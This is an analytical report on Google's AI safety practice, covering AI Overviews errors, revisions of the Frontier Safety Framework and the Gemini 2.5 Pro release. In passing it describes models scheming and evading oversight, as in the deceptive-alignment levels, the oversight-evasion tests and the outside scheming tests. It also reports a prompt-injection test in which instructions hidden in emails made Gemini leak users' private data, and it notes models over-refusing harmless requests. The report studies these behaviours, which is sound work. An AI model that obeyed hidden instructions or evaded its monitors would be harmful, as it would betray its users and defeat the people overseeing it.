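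The question about rocks fell into what Google calls a data void, a subject with little good material. Almost nobody had asked it before, and one of the few pages that discussed it was a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. The ranking system found the page, and the model summarised it as if it were serious. The pizza answer came from a discussion forum. Forums are often useful to Google for their first-hand experience, but they also contain sarcasm and deliberate nonsense. In a few other cases the model misread a page that was correct.

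Before the launch, Google red-teamed the feature, checked it against samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of real search traffic. Testing on typical queries is a good guide to what most people will see, but it could not reveal much about questions that almost nobody had asked. The launch prompted people to look for such questions, and Google said it saw nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

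Google made more than a dozen changes, aimed at types of query rather than individual answers. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions to stop them triggering overviews, and restricted the use of satire and humour. It limited the use of forum posts and other user-written material where they might give misleading advice. It also showed overviews less often where they had not proved helpful, and tightened the conditions for health questions. Unlike the image generator, AI Overviews stayed in service while Google made the changes.

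Google also reported finding a breach of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This is much narrower than an error rate, because a breach means that an overview contained something harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, and a false answer does not necessarily count. Google described the glue suggestion as "less-than-helpful advice", and it is unclear whether the total included it. The figure also covers only the breaches that Google found, and it counts a bad answer to a common question once, however many people see it.

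In May 2024 Google reported that prohibited content was very rare in AI Overviews, but it did not publish an accuracy rate. It said only that its tests had found AI Overviews on a par with featured snippets, the quoted passages that Search already displayed above its links, for which it gave no accuracy rate either.

Overviews became less common that summer. BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, found that they appeared on 11 per cent of queries at the start of June and about 7 per cent at the end, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews only show for 7% of queries, a new low*. The new restrictions don't explain the whole fall. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better* reported from the same data that the share had been falling since April, when it was about 15 per cent, so Google was already cutting back before the embarrassing answers appeared. The retreat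 was temporary, and by July 2025 the feature had more than 2 billion monthly users, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*.

### Whether haste was to blame

There is little sign that Google skipped checks to launch faster. The image generator passed several reviews, and the public had used AI Overviews for a year before its wide release. But the checks did not cover the right problems. Google's testers looked for violent and sexual pictures and for bad answers to normal searches. A few more weeks of the same work would probably not have found the false historical pictures or the answer about rocks.

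Haste explains the failures of the image generator better than those of AI Overviews. Few people would think to test a search engine by asking how many rocks to eat, but historical scenes are an ordinary request for an image generator. Checking a diversity setting on prompts where diversity is wrong is also a natural second step, which a team with more time might well have taken. Brin's remark supports this explanation.

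Yet the fault came from an effort to be careful. A company dropping safeguards to catch up would have had no reason to tune its pictures for diversity or make its model so wary of sensitive subjects. Google kept these safeguards but seems to have assumed they could do no harm, and so did not test them for side effects. A leading company could make this mistake as easily as a trailing one, and a developer proud of its caution may be especially prone to it.

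The pressure of the race shows more clearly in how widely Google released its products. Google defended AI Overviews by writing that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". That is true, and it is also a reason to release a feature to a few million people well before a few hundred million. Google had released Ultra in stages, starting with selected users and outside testers. A slower expansion of AI Overviews would not have prevented the answer about rocks, but fewer people would have been relying on the feature when Google learned how it failed.

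## The Frontier Safety Framework and its revisions

The checks on Google's first Gemini launches dealt mostly with everyday harms. For severe risks, Google relies on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on 17 May 2024, the week AI Overviews reached everyone in the United States, and presented it as preparation for risks "beyond those posed by present-day models". Four days later Google signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

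Google was the third of the leading developers to publish a frontier safety framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI, and it issued new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Over those two years the rules became longer and clearer about procedure, but vaguer about when Google would stop.

### From a threat to a decision

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Google identifies dangerous capabilities. Google begins with the fields in which it thinks a model could do the most damage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and AI systems doing AI research or escaping human control. For each field, it works out the main routes to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to enable someone to follow one of them. That set of abilities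 is a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Without added safeguards, a model at a CCL could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

To track how close a model is to each critical capability level (CCL), Google runs what it calls early-warning evaluations before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the earlier conclusions. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, because a real attacker would do the same. Google also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next round of testing.

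When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google estimates how far it still is from the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove its safety training. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, for instance by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL, it may instead move the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets a company under pressure to release a model avoid acting on a warning.

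Google has to write a safety case for any model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL), arguing in a form others can assess that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must approve the safety case before Google releases the model externally, and Google may revise it after release in response to incidents. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, observed that developers have no agreed way of deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

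Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Unlike an alert threshold, which only signals that a CCL may be near, a TCL marks a danger in its own right. A model that reaches one needs safeguards and a risk assessment, but not a safety case. Google has set two TCLs, one for help with CBRN attacks and one for models that are good at noticing their circumstances and evading oversight. Google now tests against both CCLs and TCLs, as the CBRN chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows.

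### A worked example: Cyber uplift level 1

"Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains by using a model. A model reaches Cyber uplift level 1 if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

If a new Gemini model does well enough on hacking tests to cross the alert threshold for this level, Google first has to determine whether the model could actually make serious attacks more frequent or more damaging, consulting outside experts "as needed". If Google concludes that it could not, it can release the model without a cyber safety case.

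If the answer is yes, Google recommends protecting the weights to Security Level 2+. The level comes from a scale by RAND, an American research institute, that grades security by the kind of attacker it should keep out. The plus sign stands for extra measures, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google acknowledges that state hackers might want such a model but recommends nothing stronger, arguing that defenders will have AI too and that higher security would slow innovation too much.

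Before any release, Google must also build safeguards against misuse and try to break them. When judging the remaining risk, it may consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how many people will get the model, how often people attempt such attacks, and whether a rival's public model is equally capable but less protected. The safety case then goes to the governance function. The framework requires these misuse safeguards only for external release, so Google's staff can use the model and its researchers can keep training it in the meantime.

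The definition of this threshold has changed twice. Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defined the equivalent level as a model that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. Version 2.0 (2025) defined it as a model that cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with using 2024 AI tools. Version 3.0 (2025) introduced the present wording.

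The new baseline is stricter in one respect, because it counts all the help a model gives rather than only the improvement on 2024. But Google has dropped the tenfold figure and put no number on "severe scale". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, recommended that Google make its thresholds measurable. Without numbers, an outsider who sees a test result can't easily dispute Google's conclusion that a model is below the level.

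### Four versions compared

| | 1.0 (17 May 2024) | 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Autonomy, biosecurity, cyber, AI research | CBRN, cyber, AI research, deceptive alignment | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research; misalignment for illustration | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research joined with misalignment |
| Security | Google's own levels 0 to 4, with no level assigned to any CCL | RAND level 2 for CBRN and cyber; 3 and 4 for AI research | As in 2.0, with level 2 for manipulation | Level 2+ for CBRN, cyber and manipulation; 3 and 4 for AI research |
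| When to test | Every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | "Regularly" | Before first external release, then after material gains | As in 3.0, with more detailed rules for later versions |
| Internal use | Some monitoring, at the higher safeguard levels | Monitoring of high-stakes uses, if a model could evade oversight | Safety case for large-scale use, at the AI research CCLs | Risk approval for high-risk use, at the AI research CCLs and the oversight TCL |
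| Telling governments | Under consideration | An aim, if a CCL poses an unmitigated public danger | As in 2.0 | As in 2.0 |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Named councils approve response plans | "Appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0, with a short governance section |

Early readers said version 1.0 lacked detail. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* called it "light on technical details" about how the tests would work. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that it was six pages long and suggested that readers compare it with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google had described several levels of security and deployment safeguards but had not assigned any of them to a CCL, so readers could not tell what Google would have to do if a model reached a CCL.

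Version 2.0 fixed this for security by recommending a security level for each CCL. Google DeepMind (2025) said this would show where the strongest protections were needed while leaving room for "access and innovation". The highest recommendation, RAND level 4, applies to a model that could fully automate AI research. From the start, Google attached the condition that the frontier AI field as a whole must adopt this level.

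Version 2.0 dropped some risks that version 1.0 had covered. Version 1.0 had a CCL for a model that could acquire money or other resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google removed it in version 2.0, explaining in a footnote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the danger. Version 1.0 also had two biological levels, one for helping amateurs with known threats and one for helping experts (people with a PhD or more) develop new ones. Version 2.0 replaced them with a single CBRN level about actors with few resources, and did not explain why it left out the experts.

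The levels for AI research lost their numerical examples, much as the cyber level did. In 2024 the first level covered a model that could speed up progress at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the example became a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate. Since September 2025 the level has covered a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with substantially faster progress as the result. Earlier versions also covered a model that could have this effect but had not yet done so. Google can raise an early alarm based on its own records of its research speed, which may be better evidence than a benchmark.

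In version 3.0, Google added a capability level for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. The level describes a model that can, through its interactions with people, systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. Google recommended the same security for this level as for CBRN and cyber, reasoning that harm from manipulation would build up more slowly and that society has other defences against it.

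Misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has been the least settled part of the framework. Version 1.0 left it for future work. Version 2.0 addressed "deceptive alignment", in which a system deliberately undermines human control, and set two levels. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Google proposed using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. At the second level, that monitor is no longer enough, and Google offered only further research. In version 3.0, Google called the whole section "illustrative only" and set no rules for accepting or refusing the risk.

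Version 3.1 turned the first of these levels into a TCL. Once a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from its own employees' use of the model, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. The second level has no direct successor, even though it described the more dangerous model. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, called the first level's definition "notably vague" and argued that this TCL was the most important one to get right.

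The framework's coverage of internal use improved. A developer may run a powerful model on its own systems for months before anyone outside sees it, and a model that writes the company's security software could do damage even if it is never released. Version 3.0 required a safety case for large-scale internal use of models at the AI research levels. Version 3.1 made risk the criterion instead of scale, so the rules apply even when only a few staff use a model for tasks such as building security infrastructure or automating research.

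Google's pledge to inform governments has barely changed since it first appeared in version 2.0. If a model reaches a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google will "aim to share" information with the authorities where this would help safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether a formal written policy required them to notify outside authorities about a model too dangerous to deploy. Google DeepMind chose "other" and quoted this clause. The answer was accurate, since the clause states an intention and Google decides whether a risk counts as unmitigated.

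The framework has become less clear about who makes decisions. Version 2.0 named three bodies that might approve a response plan: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 dropped the names, and version 3.1 has only a one-paragraph section on governance that names nobody. The GovAI reviewer thought version 3.1 was an improvement overall, with better security and earlier attention to risks, but objected that Google did not explain who could block a deployment or what would happen if internal teams disagreed. Google's progress report of February 2026 does name a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, but version 3.1 does not mention it. Either Google did not think to connect the two documents or it preferred to keep its options open, and neither explanation is reassuring for a rule meant to bind the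 company in a crisis.

### Did Google weaken its pledge to pause?

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". One of its reviewers said that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautioned that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But Google's texts are public, so readers can check the claim about its pledge against their wording.

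In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model set off the early-warning tests before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The aim was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without suitable security or went into use without suitable safeguards. Google's example of an additional protocol was a more precise early-warning test. It therefore promised to either pause or add protocols, but not necessarily to pause.

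Version 2.0 weakened this commitment in two ways. Google now wrote only that "the response plan may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate safeguards were available. The condition for a pause also became harder to meet. In 2024 it was enough that safeguards were not ready when the warning was triggered, but from February 2025 Google first had to judge that the readily available safeguards might not be sufficient.

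Google removed the sentence in version 3.0 and did not restore it in version 3.1. It gave no explanation in the document, whose change log lists only the earlier versions and their dates.

The institute's claim is correct about development. Since September 2025, Google's framework has contained no statement that Google would, or even might, stop training a model. Some of the substance remains in its rules for accepting risk, under which further development of a model at a CCL is acceptable if Google has protected the weights well enough. This implies that Google should not continue if the protection is inadequate. But Google does not say what it would do then, and it can declare a lower level of security adequate.

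Google still undertakes not to release a model that reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL) until the governance function has accepted the risk. In version 2.0 this rule applied only to general availability, the last of Google's three release labels, so a dangerous model could in principle have reached the public as an experimental or preview version without an approved safety case. Version 3.0 extended the rule to every external deployment, and version 3.1 keeps it. For low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, Google may now skip the full assessment of the model's abilities, but only if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. In September 2026 Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

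Google softened the pledge in February 2025, when it was still catching up, and deleted it that September, when its models were already among the best. This timing does not fit the idea that Google loosened its rules because it was losing. The institute found a similar retreat at three of Google's competitors, which suggests an industry-wide cause.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

In version 2.0, Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Read literally, this let Google drop any of the framework's rules if other developers had no similar ones.

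Google removed that sentence in version 3.0 and wrote instead that its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The new wording concerns what the rules can achieve and no longer makes Google's compliance conditional. But Google also added comparisons with other developers to the rules for individual decisions. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low", and Google may count this in favour of releasing. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar abilities.

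Google had also weakened the standard for comparing its models with others. In version 2.0, it might lower its recommended security if its model was no more capable than widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". From version 3.0, it was enough that the other public models had weaker security.

There is a serious case for such clauses. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model is least protected, so strict safeguards on Gemini achieve little if an equally good model has none. The argument is stronger for a pause. If Google alone stopped training, its rivals would continue, and within months the most capable models would probably belong to less careful developers. Google would have given up its influence over industry standards and its ability to study the newest systems, and the world might be no safer. On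 this view, an unconditional pledge is either bad policy or a promise nobody expects the company to keep, and admitting the condition is more honest.

The Future of Life Institute objected that conditions like these encourage "a collective race to the bottom". If every developer may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful one sets the standard for all without any of them breaking its own rules. Adding a poorly protected model can also do harm even if another already exists, since the new one may be easier to use, cheaper or better known.

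The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a model that works against its own developer is no less dangerous when a competitor has one too. Google seems to have accepted this, since its factors for judging misuse safeguards include a comparison with other public models, while the corresponding list for AI research and misalignment does not. The security exception still applies to both.

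Google could have made the exception harder to use. Anthropic's policy, as the institute describes it, requires the company's board and an independent trust to approve a decision to proceed if comparison with competitors played a major role in it. Google has published no such requirement. Its clause also gives the most freedom to a developer that is behind, because it can nearly always cite a rival's model that is already as capable. A developer in the lead has no such model to cite, so the same wording should have restrained Google more as Gemini improved.

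### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, the day it published version 2.0 of the framework, Google revised its AI Principles. It dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The new principles are more general and commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the framework came out ahead of an international AI summit in Paris the following week.

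In their joint announcement, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supported national security. This resembles the argument against pausing alone, but the competitors that worried them here were countries. The argument explains why Google might want to work with democratic armed forces, but it is a weaker reason for removing the limit on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that broke international norms.

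Google's staff had won the original pledge in 2018 by protesting against Project Maven, and some of them opposed the company's move away from it well before it ended. Google did the opposite of what DeepMind employees had asked for in their 2024 letter against military use. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still listed employee dissent over military contracts among DeepMind's governance problems. They also counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that had reversed earlier bans on military use since 2024, so Google was moving in the same direction as its main rivals.

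Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines the misuse it covers as "threat actors" causing harm with a model they have access to or have stolen. An army that uses Gemini as its contract allows would hardly count as a threat actor, so none of the framework's misuse levels limits what Google may build for that army.

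## The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

On 25 March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that brought it level with its rivals. The announcement included a table of benchmark scores but no model card or safety results. Google published its first safety results for the model 22 days after the release, its results on severe risks at 34 days, and an account of outside testers' findings at 84 days.

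### How far Google had caught up

Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" and had entered LMArena, a website that runs blind user rankings, in first place. Its lead there was close to 40 points on launch day, according to Buntz (2025), in *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Pro model tops LMArena by close to 40 points*. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the lead shrank to 31, with Gemini at 1,437 points, GPT-4o at 1,406 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 1,402, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. On the site's Elo scale, a 31-point lead means that users would prefer Gemini's answer to GPT-4o's about 54 times in 100. The advantage was narrow, but in June Google reported that an upgraded version was still in first place, with 1,470 points.

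Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five leading rival models on seven of twelve benchmarks. It scored 18.8 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists, while the best rival, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 14.0 per cent on the text questions alone. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at fixing real software bugs (70.3 per cent to Gemini's 63.8), and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at short factual questions (62.5 to 52.9). Google took most of the rivals' scores from their developers' reports, and the developers had not all run the tests the same way. The phrase "meaningful margins" was therefore fair for only some of the results.

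Google's benchmark lead lasted only weeks. On 16 April OpenAI released o3, which beat the newest Gemini 2.5 Pro on six of the seven benchmarks for which both had scores in Google's own comparison table from early May. Even so, Google had drawn level with the best developers. Its position had looked weaker in February, when Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked 11th of 111 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)*, but Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line, so that ranking understates what the company could do.

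### The "experimental" label

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to paying subscribers of the Gemini app and to developers in AI Studio. Four days later it opened the model to the app's free users, with tighter usage limits. Google wrote that "the team is sprinting" and that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", in a post quoted in Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet*. By June the Gemini app had 400 million users.

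Reporters soon asked where the safety report was. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation, which TIME later summarised. She said that Google had already run safety tests but that this was an "experimental" release. She explained that Google uses these limited releases to collect feedback and improve a model, and publishes the model card when the production version launches.

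This explanation does not fit what Google did. Google released the model to every user of the app, which is not a limited release in any ordinary sense. It also did not reliably publish cards for its finished models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been generally available since 5 February, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash*, but had no card when Doshi spoke. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, 69 days after the model became generally available. The experimental label did make a difference for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own list, has no entry for that model and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

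Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, while the model was still in preview and two months before the production launch that Doshi had described. Google either published the card because it had changed the model's label from experimental to preview, or published it earlier than planned because of the criticism.

A company can have good reasons to publish a safety report some weeks after a release. A launch-day deadline might push staff to rush their tests, or to spend the last days writing instead of looking for problems. But Google had said that the tests were complete, so little remained except writing them up. If important tests were not complete, the missing card was a sign of a more serious problem than a delay in publishing.

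Google had done almost the opposite with Gemini Ultra. While trailing OpenAI, it held the model back for two months, then released it with updated safety results.

### What Google published, and when

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, has a cover and seven numbered pages, which matches TIME's count of eight. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six. One full page compares the model's performance with its rivals'. The safety section takes up about two pages and mostly lists the kinds of tests Google ran, including Frontier Safety Framework tests, for which it gave no results. Google reported five automated scores for everyday harms and said that a separate internal team had found low rates of rule-breaking. The main weaknesses it admitted were that the model sometimes refused harmless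 requests and could sound "preachy". It did not mention outside testers.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that the gaps might exist because Google had not finished its safety tests, or because it had adopted a policy of withholding the results until a model reached all users. The Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then never publish separate results for versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

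On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page edition that included the results on severe risks and mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. Google updated it again on 9 May, three days after the date of a new preview version. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives the same date for general availability, so on this point Google kept to the schedule it had announced. Nolan (2025), however, wrote in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the longer report appeared in late June, months after the full version of the model.

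### The hacking tests

The most important finding in these documents was about cyberattacks. Google tested hacking skill mainly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. Its older set of challenges had stopped being informative, because the model solved nearly all the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. Google therefore added 48 challenges from an outside supplier, covering four skills that real attackers need: finding information about a target, writing hacking tools, using existing tools, and staying hidden.

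The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March model solved 6 of the 8 easy challenges in the new set, 11 of the 28 medium ones and 4 of the 12 hard ones. The hard challenges are at the level of an experienced security professional. In the June technical report, the nearly final model solved 7, 14 and 6. Google called the model's performance on the hard challenges "surprisingly high".

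Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. This rule makes sense for severe risks because a real attacker can also keep trying. But Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and most older models only 10 to 30, so the comparison between them somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

The March model's results crossed the alert threshold for Cyber uplift level 1, which version 2.0 of the framework defined as a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the level itself but thought a revised model might "in the next few months". It promised to test more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. It did not publish the response plan or the score that sets off the alert. The framework did not require Google to hold back a model that had crossed an alert threshold, but free users had been using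 this one for about a month or more before Google disclosed the warning.

Google found no other alert threshold crossed. In biology and in radiological and nuclear matters, specialists judged that the model often gave more accurate and detailed answers than its predecessors. Some answers were potentially usable, but the model could not reliably get a user past the most difficult steps. In the AI research tests in the June report, the model's best attempts scored between 50 and 125 per cent of the best solutions written by human experts. Google counted this as below the alert threshold, which it had set above human performance because the test tasks were short and self-contained. It had no dedicated test of whether the model could speed up AI research, and answered that question "likely no". In tests of whether a model could evade oversight, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five challenges in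 acting unnoticed and two of eleven in understanding and changing its own circumstances.

### Scores that changed with the test

Google's results for everyday harms are harder to use because they differ widely across the three documents, even though all three compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Change against Gemini 1.5 Pro, in percentage points | 16 April card, March model | 9 May card, March model | June report, final model |
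|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking in English text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −0.9 |
| Rule-breaking in other languages | −2.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 |
| Rule-breaking in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +18.4 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +14.8 |

Lower numbers are better in the first three rows, and higher numbers are better in the last two. The April and May columns describe the same model, and the scores moved because Google changed its tests. Google said that results from different editions were not comparable. It did not publish the underlying rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a four-point fall means a drop from 5 per cent to 1 or from 50 per cent to 46. For answers about images, an improvement in April became a slight worsening by June.

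Google did disclose a clear decline in safety from Gemini 2.0 Flash to its direct successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller model in the 2.5 family. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the April preview broke Google's content rules more often than 2.0 Flash did, by 4.1 percentage points in text and 9.6 in answers about images. In the final version, which Google released in June, the gaps had widened to 8.7 and 12.9 points.

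Google explained that it had trained the new models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the score for following instructions had risen by 33.5 points. Staff checked the answers that the automated test had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms or "not egregious". The real breaches were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly asked for, often in creative writing such as historical fiction. Google's separate internal evaluators found Flash about as safe as its predecessor.

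This is a reasonable trade, since earlier Gemini models had refused too much, and Google did publish the figures when it could have left them out. But the technical report compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, against which rule-breaking in English text had fallen by 8.2 points. Someone who read only that report would see an improvement, and would have to subtract one column from another to notice the setback since Gemini 2.0.

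The technical report also gave some absolute rates, which the cards had lacked. Google used other Gemini models to attack each new model automatically, and found violations of its policy on dangerous content in 24.3 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, down from 43.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested whether a stranger could hide instructions in an email so that Gemini, when asked to summarise it, would send the user's private information to the stranger. The best of Google's automated attacks still worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8 per cent of 500 scenarios, about a third less often than on its predecessor. This result was not public when the model was released in March, when it would have helped users decide whether to let Gemini read their email.

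### Whether Google tested the model before release

Late publication does not show that Google tested late. Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had run two kinds of test before release, development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Both deal mainly with everyday harms.

It is less clear whether Google tested for severe risks before release. In the model card of 16 April, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations and red-teaming "prior to release", and it listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among them. By 9 May it had removed the words "prior to release" and described the framework tests separately. It explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level.

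Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based on tests of the previous generation and finished the new model's severe-risk tests later, as Bankston suspected. The framework allowed this because at the time it asked only for regular testing. Google relied on the margin between each alert threshold and its critical level to cover progress between tests. The margin was wide enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed one alert threshold, for hacking, and reached no critical level. But Google could know that only by testing the new model. If it did so after 25 March, the public was already using a model that had crossed an alert threshold before Google had tested for it.

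According to both the April and May model cards, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results of the internal evaluations and "made release decisions". Google's technical report says only that the council "informs release decisions", and does not name who made them.

### What outside testers saw

All the outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google has described in detail happened after the model was public. According to the technical report, the outside groups tested the preview of 6 May, not the final version, and had access for "a number of weeks" through AI Studio, which any developer could use. The model card of 28 April already mentioned outside testers, so some groups may have started before the May preview, or Google may have been describing its usual practice.

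The groups had more freedom than Gemini Ultra's testers, because they could turn the safety filters down or off. Google paid them, let them devise their own methods, and summarised what they found:

- One group tested whether the model would deceive its users or secretly pursue a goal of its own. It found Gemini about as capable of scheming as other models, but not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm that way.
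- Testers of hacking skill found a marked improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, in line with Google's own results.
- Specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers planning a mission under limits of time and money. The model gave accurate information, but its steps were too general for them to act on.
- On radiological and nuclear weapons, the answers were accurate but lacked the necessary technical detail.

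Google also had outsiders test for radicalisation and harm to democracy, areas where it had no matching tests of its own, but it did not report what they found.

The late start matters most for chemical weapons, because Google ran multiple-choice tests in chemistry but relied on its outside testers for open-ended ones. If those testers began with the May preview, nobody had questioned the March model in depth about chemical weapons before its release or in the six weeks after.

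For months Google would not identify the testers. In April it did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AISI. The technical report mentioned only "a government body". On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, and a spokesperson then told TIME that the testers included the UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AISI only after its release on 25 March.

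In its public reply to the letter, Google said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This was accurate, but the institute received the model too late for its findings to delay the launch.

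## Did Google break its Seoul commitments?

On 29 August 2025, five months after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They said Google had broken the Seoul commitments, the voluntary pledges on severe risks that it signed in May 2024. They were right about one clause, which commits companies to explain governments' role in testing their models. On the other clauses, Google was late and unhelpful, but the wording is loose enough that it can deny breaking them.

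### The letter and Google's reply

PauseAI UK, which organised the letter, belongs to an activist movement that wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI until developers can ensure it is safe. It had already made the same three requests on 30 June at its largest demonstration up to then, outside DeepMind's London office, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). Volunteers also emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the letter.

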